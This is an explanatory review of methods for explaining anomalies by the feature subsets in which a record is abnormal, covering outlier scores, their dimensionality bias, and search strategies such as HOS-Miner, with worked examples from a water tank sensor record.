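# Explaining anomalies by the features that make them abnormal, and what such explanations leave out about the detector

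## What it means to explain an anomaly

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the records in a dataset that do not fit with the rest, such as a card payment unlike anything the customer has bought before, a vibration reading from a machine that is about to fail, or an unusual burst of network traffic. Statisticians tend to call such a record an outlier, and the literature uses the two words more or less interchangeably. *A survey on outlier explanations* (Panjei, Gruenwald and colleagues, 2022) opens with the usual definition, from the statistician Hawkins, that an outlier is an observation that departs so far from the others that one begins to suspect a different mechanism produced it.

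The suspicion may be wrong. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) gives the example of a computer user who copies and prints far more than usual for an innocent reason. The record is unusual, but someone has to investigate to find out that the activity is harmless.

A detector is a model that gives each record a number, the anomaly score, and flags the record if the score exceeds a threshold. In most applications the detector has to work from past records that nobody has labelled as normal or anomalous. The user receives only a score and, for a few records, an alert.

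An anomaly score alone gives an analyst little to go on. Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, work with 11,460 annual financial statements from 2,292 listed Indian companies, each described by 64 variables and ratios. An auditor who learns that one statement has a high score knows which company to look at but not where in the accounts to start. Dang, Assent and colleagues, in *Discriminative Features for Identifying and Interpreting Outliers*, make this complaint about scores in general. The analyst may also give up too early. A detector can flag a genuine anomaly and the analyst, faced with too many features, can fail to see what is wrong with it, so the miss rate of the whole system includes the analyst's misses as well as the detector's.

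One way to explain an anomaly is to name the features that make it abnormal. A feature is one measured property of a record, or one column in the table. A feature subset, which many papers call a subspace, is a set of features considered together without the others. Outliers can need different subsets to explain them even when they have the same neighbours. Dang and colleagues show this with photographs of one person's face. Two of the photographs stand out from the rest, one because of the area around the mouth and the middle of the face, and the other because of a pair of glasses.

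### Three ideas of abnormality, and two detectors

Calling a record abnormal in some subset of features requires a notion of abnormality, and researchers in this field mostly use three.

Under one definition, a record is abnormal if it lies in a region of low density. This assumes the data are draws from a probability distribution, whose density can be estimated around each point. Duan, Tang and colleagues use this definition in *Mining Outlying Aspects on Numeric Data*.

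Abnormality can also be measured by distance to neighbours. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) ranks records by their distance from their k-th nearest neighbour and calls the top-ranked ones outliers. In *HOS-Miner*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2004) instead add up the distances to all k nearest neighbours.

Another measure of abnormality is how easily a record can be isolated. If the data is cut at random repeatedly until the record is alone in its piece, an odd record takes fewer cuts than one among many similar ones.

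Each idea has its own formula, and the formulas behave quite differently as the subset grows.

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) presents a detector based on how easily a record can be separated from the rest. The algorithm takes a sample of the data, picks a feature at random, picks a random cut point between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the sample in two. It splits the pieces in the same way until every record is alone. The cuts form a tree, and the algorithm grows many such trees. The fewer cuts it takes on average to isolate a record, the higher the record's score. The isolation forest doesn't build a profile of normal records and look for misfits, as most earlier model-based detectors did.

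An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a record through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. After training on mostly ordinary records, it rebuilds ordinary records well and odd ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) describes autoencoders as widely adopted for unsupervised detection and gives the difficulty of explaining their output as one reason experts may not trust them.

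### A record from a water tank

*PARs* (Feng, 2023) gives the example of a water tank whose sensors record four features: the water level, whether the inlet pump is running, whether the outlet valve is open, and the temperature. One record reads Level 11.1, Pump on, Valve closed, Temperature 25.

Suppose the tank is often this full, the pump is often on, the valve is often closed, and 25 is an ordinary temperature. Checking one feature at a time then finds nothing. Checking pairs may not help either, because a full tank with a closed valve is fine if the pump is off, a running pump with a closed valve is normal when filling an empty tank, and a full tank with a running pump is fine if the valve is open. The anomaly appears only in the combination of level, pump and valve. When the level is above 10 and the pump is still adding water, the valve should be open, and according to Feng, the tank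 may explode if it isn't.

Four features give fifteen non-empty subsets, and {Level, Pump, Valve} is the smallest one in which this record stands out. The record can count as abnormal there under all three definitions. Hardly any other record has this combination, so the density is low and the nearest neighbours all differ in a relevant feature. A tree that happens to cut on level, then pump, then valve can isolate the record in three steps.

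Panjei and colleagues find two readings of "outlying attributes" in the literature. Some algorithms look for the smallest subset of features in which the record's outlier score exceeds a threshold. Others give each feature a number for its contribution to the abnormality and keep the features whose number exceeds a threshold. The list of these numbers, called a feature attribution, can also serve as an explanation.

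The two readings can disagree about the same record. In an illustrative table, Feng gives the tank record weights of 0.4 for the valve, 0.3 for the level, 0.2 for the pump and 0.1 for the temperature. A threshold of 0.15 keeps the same three features as before, but a threshold of 0.25 drops the pump, which is needed to explain why a closed valve is a problem.

### Why is it abnormal, and why did the detector flag it?

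So far, the explanation of the tank record has not involved the detector. This is typical of the field, and easy to miss, because "explain this anomaly" can mean explaining either why the record is abnormal or why this detector flagged it.

The features that make a record abnormal can differ from the ones that made the detector flag it. Suppose the engineers fitted their detector to readings from a cold winter, when the water never rose above 15 degrees. That detector might flag the record on temperature alone, and would have flagged it even with the valve open. {Level, Pump, Valve} would still correctly describe how the record differs from the plant's ordinary data, but it would be a false explanation of the alert.

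Each of the two questions has its own standard. Correctness about the data is the degree to which an explanation names the features that are abnormal, whether or not the detector used them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the detector responds to. The explanation in the winter example is entirely correct about the data but unfaithful to the detector.

Some papers state whether they explain the data or the detector. Jadhav and colleagues distinguish explainable AI, which explains a model's reasoning, from the search for the features that make a point anomalous. In their problem statement, the anomalous record comes from a detection technique "unknown to us", and nobody can explain the reasoning of an unknown model. Feng likewise observes that most methods of this kind explain why the data are abnormal, not why the algorithm judged them so, because users mainly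 want help with diagnosis. That seems reasonable for an operator responding to an alert, but less so for an engineer deciding whether to trust the next one.

Panjei and colleagues define outlying attributes as those responsible for an outlier's abnormality, but a few paragraphs later they describe an analyst searching for the attributes responsible for the detection. In the winter example, those are different attributes.

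### What the explanation is computed from

The surest guide to which question a method can answer is what the method gets to see.

A data-only explanation is computed from the record and some reference data, without using the detector. For example, one method in Jadhav and colleagues' audit system looks for a fixed number of conditions, each of the form "this feature is at most (or at least) the record's own value", chosen so that as few other records as possible meet all of them. With three conditions, the explanation for the tank record would be something like "level at least 11.1, pump on, valve closed".

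A query-based explanation comes from feeding altered inputs to the detector and watching the output. For example, one can open the valve in a copy of the tank record and see whether the score falls, then put the valve back and change the temperature. The two standard tools are SHAP, which estimates each feature's share of the output by sampling combinations of features, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's responses around the record. Both come from general work on explaining predictions. They take hundreds to thousands of queries for each record, according to Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*.

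An explanation from internals uses the detector's own computation, such as its weights, layers or split points. *AD-MERCS* (2023) describes a detector made of trees that can show which trees flagged a record and why. On a dataset of animals it flags the scorpion, partly because animals that do not lay eggs usually have teeth, and the scorpion in the data neither lays eggs nor has teeth. Diop's own detector scores a record by projecting the data onto many directions and measuring how far the record lies from the rest along each. The directions in which it lies far from the rest also serve as the explanation.

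Diop lists the isolation forest among the detectors that return a score without identifying the features behind it. That is true of the output, but it overlooks the trees, which consist of cuts on named features. *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) uses a fitted isolation forest to compute a signature for each record, marking the features that contributed to the record's score. In its examples, the records are spectra, and the signatures mark the parts that made each spectrum look anomalous.

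The term "model-agnostic" is unhelpful here because it covers more than one of these kinds. It describes any method that can be used with any detector, which includes data-only methods, which never use the detector, and query-based methods, which need only its outputs.

| Kind of explanation | Consults the detector? | Model-agnostic? | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | No | Yes | Why is this record abnormal? |
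| Query-based | Yes, through its outputs | Yes | Why did this detector flag it? |
| From internals | Yes, through its workings | No | Why did this detector flag it? |

Feng's table lists seven methods' explanations of the tank record under one heading, model-agnostic methods, which can hide an important difference between them. One method, ATON, trains a small neural network to separate the record from normal data and reads off a weight for each feature. The table gives ATON and SHAP the same four numbers, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, except that SHAP's number for temperature carries a downward arrow. But ATON's numbers describe how the record differs from other records, while SHAP's describe what pushes the detector's output up or down. If a different detector also flags this record, SHAP's numbers may change, but ATON's should not.

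*On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) similarly divides explainers into those specific to one detection algorithm and those that are "detector-agnostic". This distinction is useful for choosing software, but it leaves open whether a detector-agnostic explainer uses the detector at all.

The name of a tool also doesn't settle whether its explanations describe the detector. Jadhav and colleagues compare five methods on companies that a regression model had flagged. They ran two of these, SHAP and LIME, on a separate random forest classifier, trained for the purpose on labels derived from audit reports. Another method uses a model's internals, the paths of an isolation forest, but that model hadn't flagged the companies either. All five sets of explanations may be correct about the accounts, but none of them comes from the regression model that flagged the companies.

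### One task under several names

The question about the data is the older one in this literature. In *Finding Intensional Knowledge of Distance-Based Outliers*, Knorr and Ng (1999) complained that existing studies only identified outliers, and asked for a description of why an outlier is exceptional. They wanted to use this description to check whether the outlier was valid and to understand the data better.

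Five years later Zhang and colleagues turned this into a search problem. Their system started with a given record and looked for the feature subsets in which it stands out, which they called its outlying subspaces. They described this as going from "outlier → spaces", whereas earlier methods went from "space → outliers" by fixing a set of features and then finding the records that stand out in it.

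Later papers gave the task different names. Micenkova, Dang and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Outliers by Subspace Separability*, called it outlier explanation. Their method takes an outlier from any existing detector and returns subspaces that separate it from the normal records. Dang and colleagues called the task outlier interpretation in 2014, and Duan and colleagues called it outlying aspect mining in 2015. Vinh, Chan and colleagues, in *Discovering Outlying Aspects in Large Datasets*, list these names and a couple of others, and choose outlying aspect mining as the most general. They also name one approach score-and-search, which computes how abnormal the record is in many subsets of features and returns the best-scoring subsets.

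They prefer the 2015 name because the record under study, the query, need not be an outlier. Duan and colleagues take the basketball player Joe Johnson, one of 220 guards in the 2012–13 NBA season, and ask what is most distinctive about him. On the three statistics they look at, he stands out most for his scoring in relation to his personal fouls. A university might ask the same about an applicant who is unremarkable overall, and a doctor might ask how one cancer patient differs from others.

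Zhang and colleagues set a threshold, so their search could return nothing, which meant that the record was not an outlier in any subspace. Duan and colleagues instead rank the feature subsets for a given record against one another, and they point out that every query then has at least one outlying subspace. Such a method will return a subset of features even for an ordinary reading from the water tank, so getting an explanation is no evidence that the detector was right to flag the record.

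## Measuring how abnormal a record is in a subset of features

A score-and-search method must score how abnormal the record is in each subset of features, then compare the scores. Most anomaly scores come from detection, where they are used to compare different records on the same features. Duan and colleagues point out that this is straightforward, but that comparing one record across subsets is harder because each subset has its own scale and distribution.

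Suppose the water tank record scores 2 on {Temperature} and 5 on {Level, Pump, Valve}. The second score may be higher because the record is more abnormal in those features, or because three features produce a higher score than one for any record. In the latter case, the search will favour large subsets, and the operator will read explanations that include irrelevant features. This tendency is called dimensionality bias, and most of the work on scores has been an attempt to remove it.

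### Distances grow with every feature

The oldest score for this purpose is the sum of distances to the k nearest neighbours that Zhang and colleagues used in HOS-Miner. They call it the outlying degree:

$$OD_S(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_S(q,o_i)$$

Here $q$ is the record, $S$ is the subset of features, $o_1,\dots,o_k$ are the nearest neighbours of $q$ in $S$, and $d_S$ is the Euclidean distance computed from the features in $S$ alone.

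With k = 1, a record's score is the distance to its nearest neighbour. Suppose the same neighbour is nearest in each of two features and in both together. If it is 3 units away in one feature and 4 in the other, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away in both together. The pair therefore scores higher than either feature alone, even though combining them has not made the record more abnormal.

This happens with any data because an extra feature adds a square to the squared distance, and a square is never negative. The nearest neighbours may change when a feature is added, but the k nearest in the larger subset are all at least as close in the smaller one, and the smaller subset's own k nearest neighbours have a total distance no greater than theirs. So the sum of distances can never fall when features are added. Zhang's *Detecting Outlying Subspaces for High-Dimensional Data* gives this proof and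 also divides each difference by the feature's range so that units don't affect the result. The bias remains because the terms are still never negative. Adding temperature to {Level, Pump, Valve} raises the tank record's outlying degree or leaves it the same, even though the temperature is ordinary.

HOS-Miner applies a threshold to this score and returns only the smallest subsets that pass, but a single threshold for subsets of all sizes creates a difficulty of its own. Zhang sets it at

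$$T=C\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\overline{OD}_i^{\,2}}$$

where $\overline{OD}_i$ is the average outlying degree in feature $i$ alone, $d$ is the number of features, and $C$ is usually 2 or 3. The square root approximates the average outlying degree in the full set of features. If all the single-feature averages are equal, the threshold is $C\sqrt{d}$ times that average. With 100 features and C = 2, a record's outlying degree in a single feature has to be 20 times the average before that feature counts as outlying, while in the full set about twice the average is enough. A record that is odd in exactly one respect can easily fail the first test.

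The same property that causes the bias is convenient for searching, because a subset that fails the threshold rules out everything inside it.

### Densities usually shrink

Duan and colleagues use density instead, with a kernel density estimate. The estimate places a smooth bump over every record in the data and adds up the heights of the bumps at the point where the query lies:

$$f_S(q)=\frac{1}{n(2\pi)^{|S|/2}\prod_{i\in S}h_i}\;\sum_{o\in O}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{(q_i-o_i)^2}{2h_i^2}\Big)$$

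Here $n$ is the number of records in the dataset $O$, $|S|$ is the number of features in the subset, and the bandwidth $h_i$ is the width of the bumps in feature $i$. Duan and colleagues set $h_i$ to $1.06\,\min(\sigma, R/1.34)\,n^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation and $R$ is the distance between its first and third quartiles. Using the smaller of $\sigma$ and $R/1.34$ keeps a few extreme values from widening the bumps.

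Densities from different subsets of features are in different units. If the records spread evenly between 0 and 10 in each of two unrelated features, the density is 1/10 in either feature and 1/100 in the pair. This tenfold drop is the same for every record, so it doesn't measure how abnormal any particular record is. Changing a water level from metres to centimetres also divides its density by a hundred.

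Both Duan and colleagues and Vinh and colleagues show that density does not always favour larger subsets. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. A feature whose values all lie between 0 and 0.1 has a density of about 10, so adding it to a subset raises the joint density. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the scale of the features, which is arguably worse than a predictable bias.

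In practice the bias tends to be towards large subsets. Vinh and colleagues generated 1,000 records with ten features, used each record in turn as the query, and scored every subset of up to five features. Under both the outlying degree and the raw density, the top-ranked subsets tended to be the larger ones.

### Ranking the densities

Duan and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the density itself and ask where the record comes in the order. They compute the density of every record in the subset, sort from lowest to highest, and take the query's position:

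$$rank_S(q)=|\{o\in O: f_S(o)<f_S(q)\}|+1$$

Rank 1 means that no record has a lower density. Changing a feature's units no longer matters, because it doesn't change the order of the densities. The fraction in front of the sum in the density formula is the same for all records, so dropping it doesn't change the order either. Duan and colleagues call the remaining sum the quasi-density. If a record has the same rank in a subset of features and in a larger subset that contains it, they discard the larger subset as redundant.

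Their smallest example has four objects and two features. The ranks, in brackets, follow from the quasi-densities.

| Object | Value of D1 | Value of D2 | Quasi-density in {D1} | Quasi-density in {D2} | Quasi-density in {D1, D2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 14.23 | 1.50 | 2.229 (4th) | 1.832 (2nd) | 1.305 (3rd) |
| o2 | 13.20 | 1.78 | 2.220 (3rd) | 2.529 (4th) | 1.300 (2nd) |
| o3 | 13.16 | 2.31 | 2.187 (2nd) | 1.626 (1st) | 1.185 (1st) |
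| o4 | 14.37 | 1.97 | 2.113 (1st) | 2.474 (3rd) | 1.314 (4th) |

Object o2 looks ordinary in each feature, ranking 3rd in one and 4th in the other, but it ranks 2nd in the pair because it has neighbours in each feature and hardly any in both at once, much like the tank record with its level, pump and valve. An object's quasi-density is a sum to which the object itself contributes 1 and the others contribute less the further away they are. In D1, o3 is almost on top of o2 and contributes 0.997. In D2, o4 and o1 are nearby and contribute 0.79 and 0.59. But o3 is far from o2 in D2, and the other two are far from it in D1, so in the pair the three contributions shrink to 0.15, 0.06 and 0.08.

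Conversely, object o4 is the most outlying in D1 but the least outlying in the pair. A record's rank in single features therefore doesn't limit how high or low it can rank in combinations, so a search cannot prune by rank the way HOS-Miner prunes by distance.

In the last column of the table, the quasi-densities of the objects ranked 2nd, 3rd and 4th differ by only about one per cent. Duan and colleagues warn that in large subsets, where all the densities are tiny, such small differences may come from noise or the choice of bandwidth. They limit the size of the subsets they consider partly for this reason and partly because people find large subsets hard to understand.

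Ranking is also slow. The basic method ranks a single record by computing the density of all n records, and each density is a sum over n records, so the running time grows with n².

### What it would mean for a score to be unbiased

Vinh and colleagues were the first to define the property that earlier researchers had wanted, borrowing the idea from measures that compare two clusterings of the same data. Some of those measures rise with the number of clusters even when the clusterings are unrelated. The usual correction adjusts the measure so that the value expected by chance stays constant as the number of clusters changes.

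For outlyingness they need a similar baseline, a situation in which adding features ought to make no difference. They choose data spread uniformly over a bounded region, where no record is much of an outlier and more features should not create any. A score $\rho$ is dimensionally unbiased if, for a sample of $n$ records from a uniform distribution, its average over all the records does not depend on the number of features:

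$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\in O}\rho_S(q)=\text{constant with respect to }|S|$$

The density rank passes. Whatever the subset, the n records occupy the places 1 to n (with ties broken arbitrarily), so the average rank is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+n}{n}=\frac{n+1}{2}$$

Vinh and colleagues propose a second normalisation, the Z-score, which gives a record's distance from the average in standard deviations:

$$Z(f_S(q))=\frac{f_S(q)-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

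Here $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the densities of all the records in the subset. A large negative Z-score indicates an outlier. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the average Z-score is 0 in every subset. The variance is also the same in every subset, at 1 for Z-scores and (n² − 1)/12 for ranks from 1 to n.

Neither proof uses any property of density, so ranking or standardising makes any score unbiased. The proofs don't rely on the uniform distribution either, so the average rank is (n + 1)/2 and the average standardised score is 0 for all data. Vinh and colleagues therefore wonder whether the two normalisations are "overly strong". They argue that if a dataset were built with more outliers in larger subsets, average outlyingness should rise with subset size, but under these two scores it cannot.

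Samariya, Aryal and Ting (2020), in *A new effective and efficient measure for outlying aspect mining*, go further and argue that the definition is insufficient, because dividing each density by the average density would satisfy it. They seem to be right, since a useless score that gave every record the number 7 would also be unbiased. They leave finding a better definition as an open question.

A measure that meets the definition can still lead to a biased search, because the definition concerns the average over all records in one subset, while a search keeps the best result for one record over many subsets. Ten features give 10 single features, 45 pairs and 252 sets of five, so sets of five have more opportunities to produce the best result by chance.

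### What a rank throws away

Ranking records by density gives their order but not the size of the gaps between them. Vinh and colleagues illustrate this with one query in two pairs of features. In the first pair, the query has the lowest density of all the records, so its rank is 1, and its Z-score is −2.80. In the second pair, four other records have lower densities, so it ranks 5th, but its Z-score is −3.25. A search by rank returns the first pair, while a search by Z-score returns the second, where the query lies further from the bulk of the data.

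A search that prefers features in which a record ranks as the most unusual can choose the wrong ones, as Samariya and colleagues found on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 records and ten features. The dataset contains 19 outliers whose abnormal features are known. Searching by density rank recovered exactly the right features for only 5 of them. In 13 of the 14 failures, the search returned the right features plus one that did not belong.

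The likely reason is that five of the outliers are abnormal in the same pair of features, {8, 9}, and only one of them can rank first there. The search returned {8, 9} for one of the five, and {8, 9} plus a different third feature for each of the other four. A search by rank can add an irrelevant feature because it happens to move the query above the other outliers. The density rank can therefore produce explanations with irrelevant features even though it satisfies the definition of unbiasedness exactly.

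The Z-score did much better in the same experiment, with 18 of 19 correct, but it has a fault of its own. Samariya and colleagues found it in Pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits with 16 features. They compare two subsets of three features each, so size is not the issue:

| Subset | Density of the record | Standard deviation of the densities | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {7, 8, 13} | 21.30 | 57.3 | −2.10 |
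| {2, 10, 13} | 1.20 | 34.2 | −1.25 |

The record stands out more on a plot of {2, 10, 13}, and its density there is far lower, yet the Z-score ranks {7, 8, 13} higher. Samariya and colleagues conclude that the Z-score is biased towards subsets whose densities vary a lot.

The example is convincing but the diagnosis looks wrong. When a record's density is below the mean, a larger standard deviation brings its Z-score closer to zero, so the larger standard deviation of {7, 8, 13} made the record look less outlying there. A better explanation is that densities cannot be negative, so a Z-score can never go below −μ/σ. The figures in the table imply a mean density of about 142 in {7, 8, 13} and about 44 in {2, 10, 13}, with lowest possible Z-scores of about −2.5 and −1.3. The record's density is 3 per cent of the mean in {2, 10, 13}, which is almost as low as possible, and 15 per cent in {7,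 8, 13}. Its Z-score is still further below zero in {7, 8, 13}, because Z-scores can go much lower there.

### Counting cuts: the isolation path

Rank and Z-score both need the density of every record in every subset. Vinh and colleagues also propose a score that needs no densities or distances. They adapt the isolation forest by following only the branch of each tree that contains the one record of interest.

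For a query and a subset of features, one isolation path goes as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the data, usually 256 records, and include the query.
2. Pick one feature of the subset at random, and a random cut point between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Throw away the records on the other side of the cut from the query, and add 1 to the path length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the query is alone. If all the remaining records have the same value in the chosen feature, stop there and add the average path length for a sample of that size.

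The score is the average length of many paths, 500 in most of their experiments, and a low score marks an outlier. In one test they placed 1,000 records around a circle and the query at its centre, so the query's value in each of the two features was unremarkable on its own. The query's average path was still clearly shorter than that of a randomly chosen record on the circle, and the average settled after about 100 paths.

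The isolation path is unbiased without any normalisation, and the proof is worth following because this time the uniform distribution does some work. Let L(n) be the average path length over all n records of a sample. With one record no cut is needed, so L(1) = 0. With more, the first cut falls into one of the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring values, and for uniform data each gap is equally likely. A cut after the i-th value leaves i records on one side and n − i on the other, so

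$$L(n)=1+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Big(\frac{i}{n}L(i)+\frac{n-i}{n}L(n-i)\Big)$$

The two halves of the sum are mirror images. Multiplying through by n(n − 1) gives

$$n(n-1)L(n)=n(n-1)+2\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} i\,L(i)$$

Subtracting the same equation for n − 1 removes almost the whole sum and leaves L(n) = L(n − 1) + 2/n. Adding up these steps from 2 to n gives

$$L(n)=2H(n)-2,\qquad H(n)=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

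For a sample of 256, this is about 10.2 cuts. The derivation does not depend on the number of features, because each cut uses one feature however many there are.

Vinh and colleagues checked this on uniform data with 2 to 20 features, and the averages matched the formula. On clustered data, the average path length rose slightly with the number of features. This is not a flaw in the score, because its average should be able to change with the data, unlike that of rank or Z-score, given the doubt Vinh and colleagues themselves raised about normalisation.

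### Comparing a record with its neighbours

Some records are abnormal only in comparison with their neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, describe a dataset with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. The stray point is closer to its neighbours than the members of the loose cluster are to theirs, so a distance threshold that flags it will also flag many ordinary points. Their local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

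The computation starts from a smoothed distance. The reachability distance from $p$ to a neighbour $o$ is the true distance or the distance from $o$ to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This evens out random differences between points that are very close together. The local density of $p$, written $lrd(p)$, is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $p$ to its k nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor is then the average, over those neighbours, of their local density divided by that of $p$:

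$$LOF(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{lrd(o)}{lrd(p)}$$

A value of 3 means that the neighbours are on average three times as densely surrounded as the point itself.

Breunig and colleagues designed the local outlier factor to detect anomalies, but Vinh and colleagues point out that it also suits comparing subsets of features. Both densities in the ratio come from the same subset, so an extra feature affects the scale of both in the same way. Breunig and colleagues prove that deep inside a cluster the factor lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, where ε is small if the reachability distances in the cluster are all similar. Vinh and colleagues take this to mean that the score is approximately unbiased, and its average stayed flat on uniform data with up to 20 features. The proof covers only ordinary points, and does not show that a factor of 3 is equally surprising in two features and in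 five.

The isolation path has more trouble with local outliers. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Outlying Aspect Mining Methods*, Samariya, Ma and Aryal (2020) say it cannot detect them at all, and give this as the main reason to prefer a newer score called SiNNE.

### SiNNE: is the record inside any ball?

Samariya, Aryal and Ting introduced SiNNE, short for "simple isolation score using nearest neighbour ensemble", in the same paper as the Pendigits example. For each subset of features, it draws 100 random samples, normally of 8 records each, and puts a ball around every record in a sample. The ball's radius is the distance to the nearest other record in that sample. The query scores 1 for a sample if it falls outside all the balls, and 0 otherwise. Its final score is the average over the 100 samples.

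Suppose the only feature is temperature and the sample has three records, at 20, 21 and 25 degrees. The first two are each other's nearest neighbours, so their balls cover 19 to 21 and 20 to 22. The third is 4 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so its ball covers 21 to 29. A query at 18 degrees falls outside all three balls, though it is only 2 degrees from the nearest sampled record, while a query at 28 degrees is 3 degrees from the nearest record but falls inside a ball, because records in that region are further apart. The score therefore adapts to local density without computing it.

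The evidence that SiNNE is unbiased is weaker than the evidence for the isolation path. The paper gives an informal argument that each ball covers less of the space as features are added, but so do the normal records. Samariya and Ma (2022), in *A New Dimensionality-Unbiased Score for Efficient and Effective Outlying Aspect Mining*, add a demonstration on uniform data with 2 to 20 features, in which the average score stayed flat. They give no proof and did not test single features. The score is also coarse. With 100 samples it can take only 101 values, so a record that lies far out in several subsets may score 1 in all of them.

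SiNNE found the right features for all 19 planted outliers in the ten-feature dataset, compared with 18 for the Z-score and 5 for the density rank. Samariya and Ma tested 40 more outliers in datasets of 20 to 100 features, and SiNNE got all 40 right, the Z-score 39 and the density rank 5. SiNNE beat the Z-score by only one outlier each time, so on this evidence its main advantage is speed.

Samariya and Ma also report a much larger advantage on real data, which deserves less weight. They took 30 records that an isolation forest had picked out as outliers, and since nobody knows which features are truly abnormal in those records, they made up a measure of quality. It is the average similarity between the query and the rest of the data in the chosen subset, with lower values counting as better:

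$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(1-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{2(q_i-x_i)^2}{q_i+x_i}\Big)$$

By this measure, SiNNE gave the best subset for 28 of the 30 records. But as long as the feature values are not negative, adding a feature can only lower the similarity or leave it unchanged, so the measure is biased toward larger subsets, as the outlying degree from 2004 is. SiNNE returned two or three features for 28 of the 30 records. The only other method to finish on all six datasets, a Z-score based on a density estimate that needs less computation, returned a single feature every time. The bias would therefore favour SiNNE whether or not the extra features belonged in the explanation.

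The isolation forest only chose the records in this experiment, so a record it flagged for short isolation paths in the full set of features may well be explained in terms of balls or kernel densities.

### Cost, bias and readability

In Samariya, Aryal and Ting's experiments, SiNNE was much faster than the density rank and the density Z-score. A search on Pendigits took an average of 1 second per record with SiNNE and about three hours with either density score. On Shuttle, which has 49,097 records, it took 1 second with SiNNE and about 35 hours with the density scores. On two larger datasets, SiNNE took about half a minute, while the density scores did not finish within ten days. Neither of the SiNNE papers includes the isolation path in its comparisons, although it is the only older score with a similar speed advantage and the survey by Samariya, Ma and Aryal ranks it as faster than SiNNE.

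In the table below, n is the number of records, m the number of features in the subset, t the number of random samples and ψ the size of each sample. The amounts of computation are for scoring one record in one subset. Vinh and colleagues made the readability judgements, which they admit are subjective, for every measure except SiNNE, which did not exist at the time.

| Score | Cost grows with | Dimensionality bias | Readability |
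|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying degree | n·m | Towards larger subsets, always | Fair: a sum of distances |
| Kernel density | n·m | Usually towards larger subsets, depending on the features' scale | Fair: a density, in units that change with the subset |
| Density rank | n²·m | None on average, for any data | Best: a place in a list |
| Density Z-score | n²·m | None on average, for any data | Good: standard deviations from the mean |
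| Local outlier factor | n·m + n log n, times a factor for the size of the neighbourhood | Approximately none on uniform data | Poor: a ratio of smoothed densities |
| Isolation path | t·ψ | None on uniform data, with proof | Fair: an average number of cuts |
| SiNNE | t·ψ²·m | None seen on uniform data, without proof | Good: the share of samples in which the record falls outside every ball |

The isolation path and SiNNE need no more computation for a larger dataset, because both work from samples of fixed size. Vinh and colleagues timed the isolation path on up to ten million records and saw no appreciable increase.

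Other researchers have kept density as the measure and tried to compute it faster. *A simple efficient density estimator that enables fast systematic search* (2017) replaces the smooth bumps with a grid and counts the records in the query's cell and the cells around it. According to the survey, this speeds up the search by about two orders of magnitude. But grid densities, like kernel densities, are not comparable across subsets of different sizes, so they still need the Z-score and its pass over all the records. Feng describes a 2023 method called SOAM, which fits one model, a sum-product network, to the joint distribution of all the features. One can drop any features from this network and quickly get the distribution of the rest. SOAM can therefore compute the record's score in each subset from that one model, while the other density methods have to return to the data for each subset.

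## Searching the possible subsets

A dataset with d features has 2^d − 1 non-empty subsets, because each feature is either included or left out. A person could check the 15 subsets of the water tank's four features by hand. Thirty features give more than a billion subsets, and 100 features give about 1.27 × 10³⁰, too many to check even with the score that is fastest to compute.

Limiting the size of the subsets greatly shortens the search. Explanations with more than about five features are hard to read, so Duan and colleagues stop at five by default. For 30 features, that leaves 30 single features, 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, 27,405 sets of four and 142,506 sets of five, or 174,436 subsets in all. At a thousandth of a second per score, the search takes three minutes. At one second per score, it takes two days, and with 100 features it would take two and a half years.

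Most methods therefore skip some subsets. HOS-Miner and OAMiner skip a subset only when scoring it is provably unnecessary. Beam search skips subsets that merely look unpromising, which is faster but can miss the right one.

### HOS-Miner: pruning with a score that never falls

HOS-Miner scores a record by summing the distances to its nearest neighbours, and adding features never lowers this score. A record that scores below the threshold in one subset of features therefore also scores below it in every smaller subset of those features, and a record that reaches the threshold still reaches it when more features are added.

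Suppose the tank record passes in {Level, Pump, Valve} and fails in each of the three triples that include temperature. These four scores are enough to decide all 15 subsets, because the pass means the record also passes in the full set of four features, and the three failures mean it also fails in all six pairs and all four single features.

The saving depends on where the search starts, and nobody knows in advance whether a record will pass or fail in a given subset. To estimate the chances, Zhang and colleagues first run the search on a few randomly chosen records and note what share of the subsets of each size passed. For a new record, HOS-Miner multiplies these shares by the work that a pass or a failure would save, and starts with the subset size that has the largest expected saving. It measures the work saved by adding up the number of features in each skipped subset. With four features,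 a failure in {1, 2, 3} lets the search skip three single features and three pairs, which saves 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9. A pass in {1, 4} lets it skip two triples and the full set, which saves 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. HOS-Miner updates its estimates during the search and stops when it knows whether the record passes or fails in every subset.

At the end, HOS-Miner keeps only the smallest passing subsets. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a record with four features passes in seven subsets, but the user sees only {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

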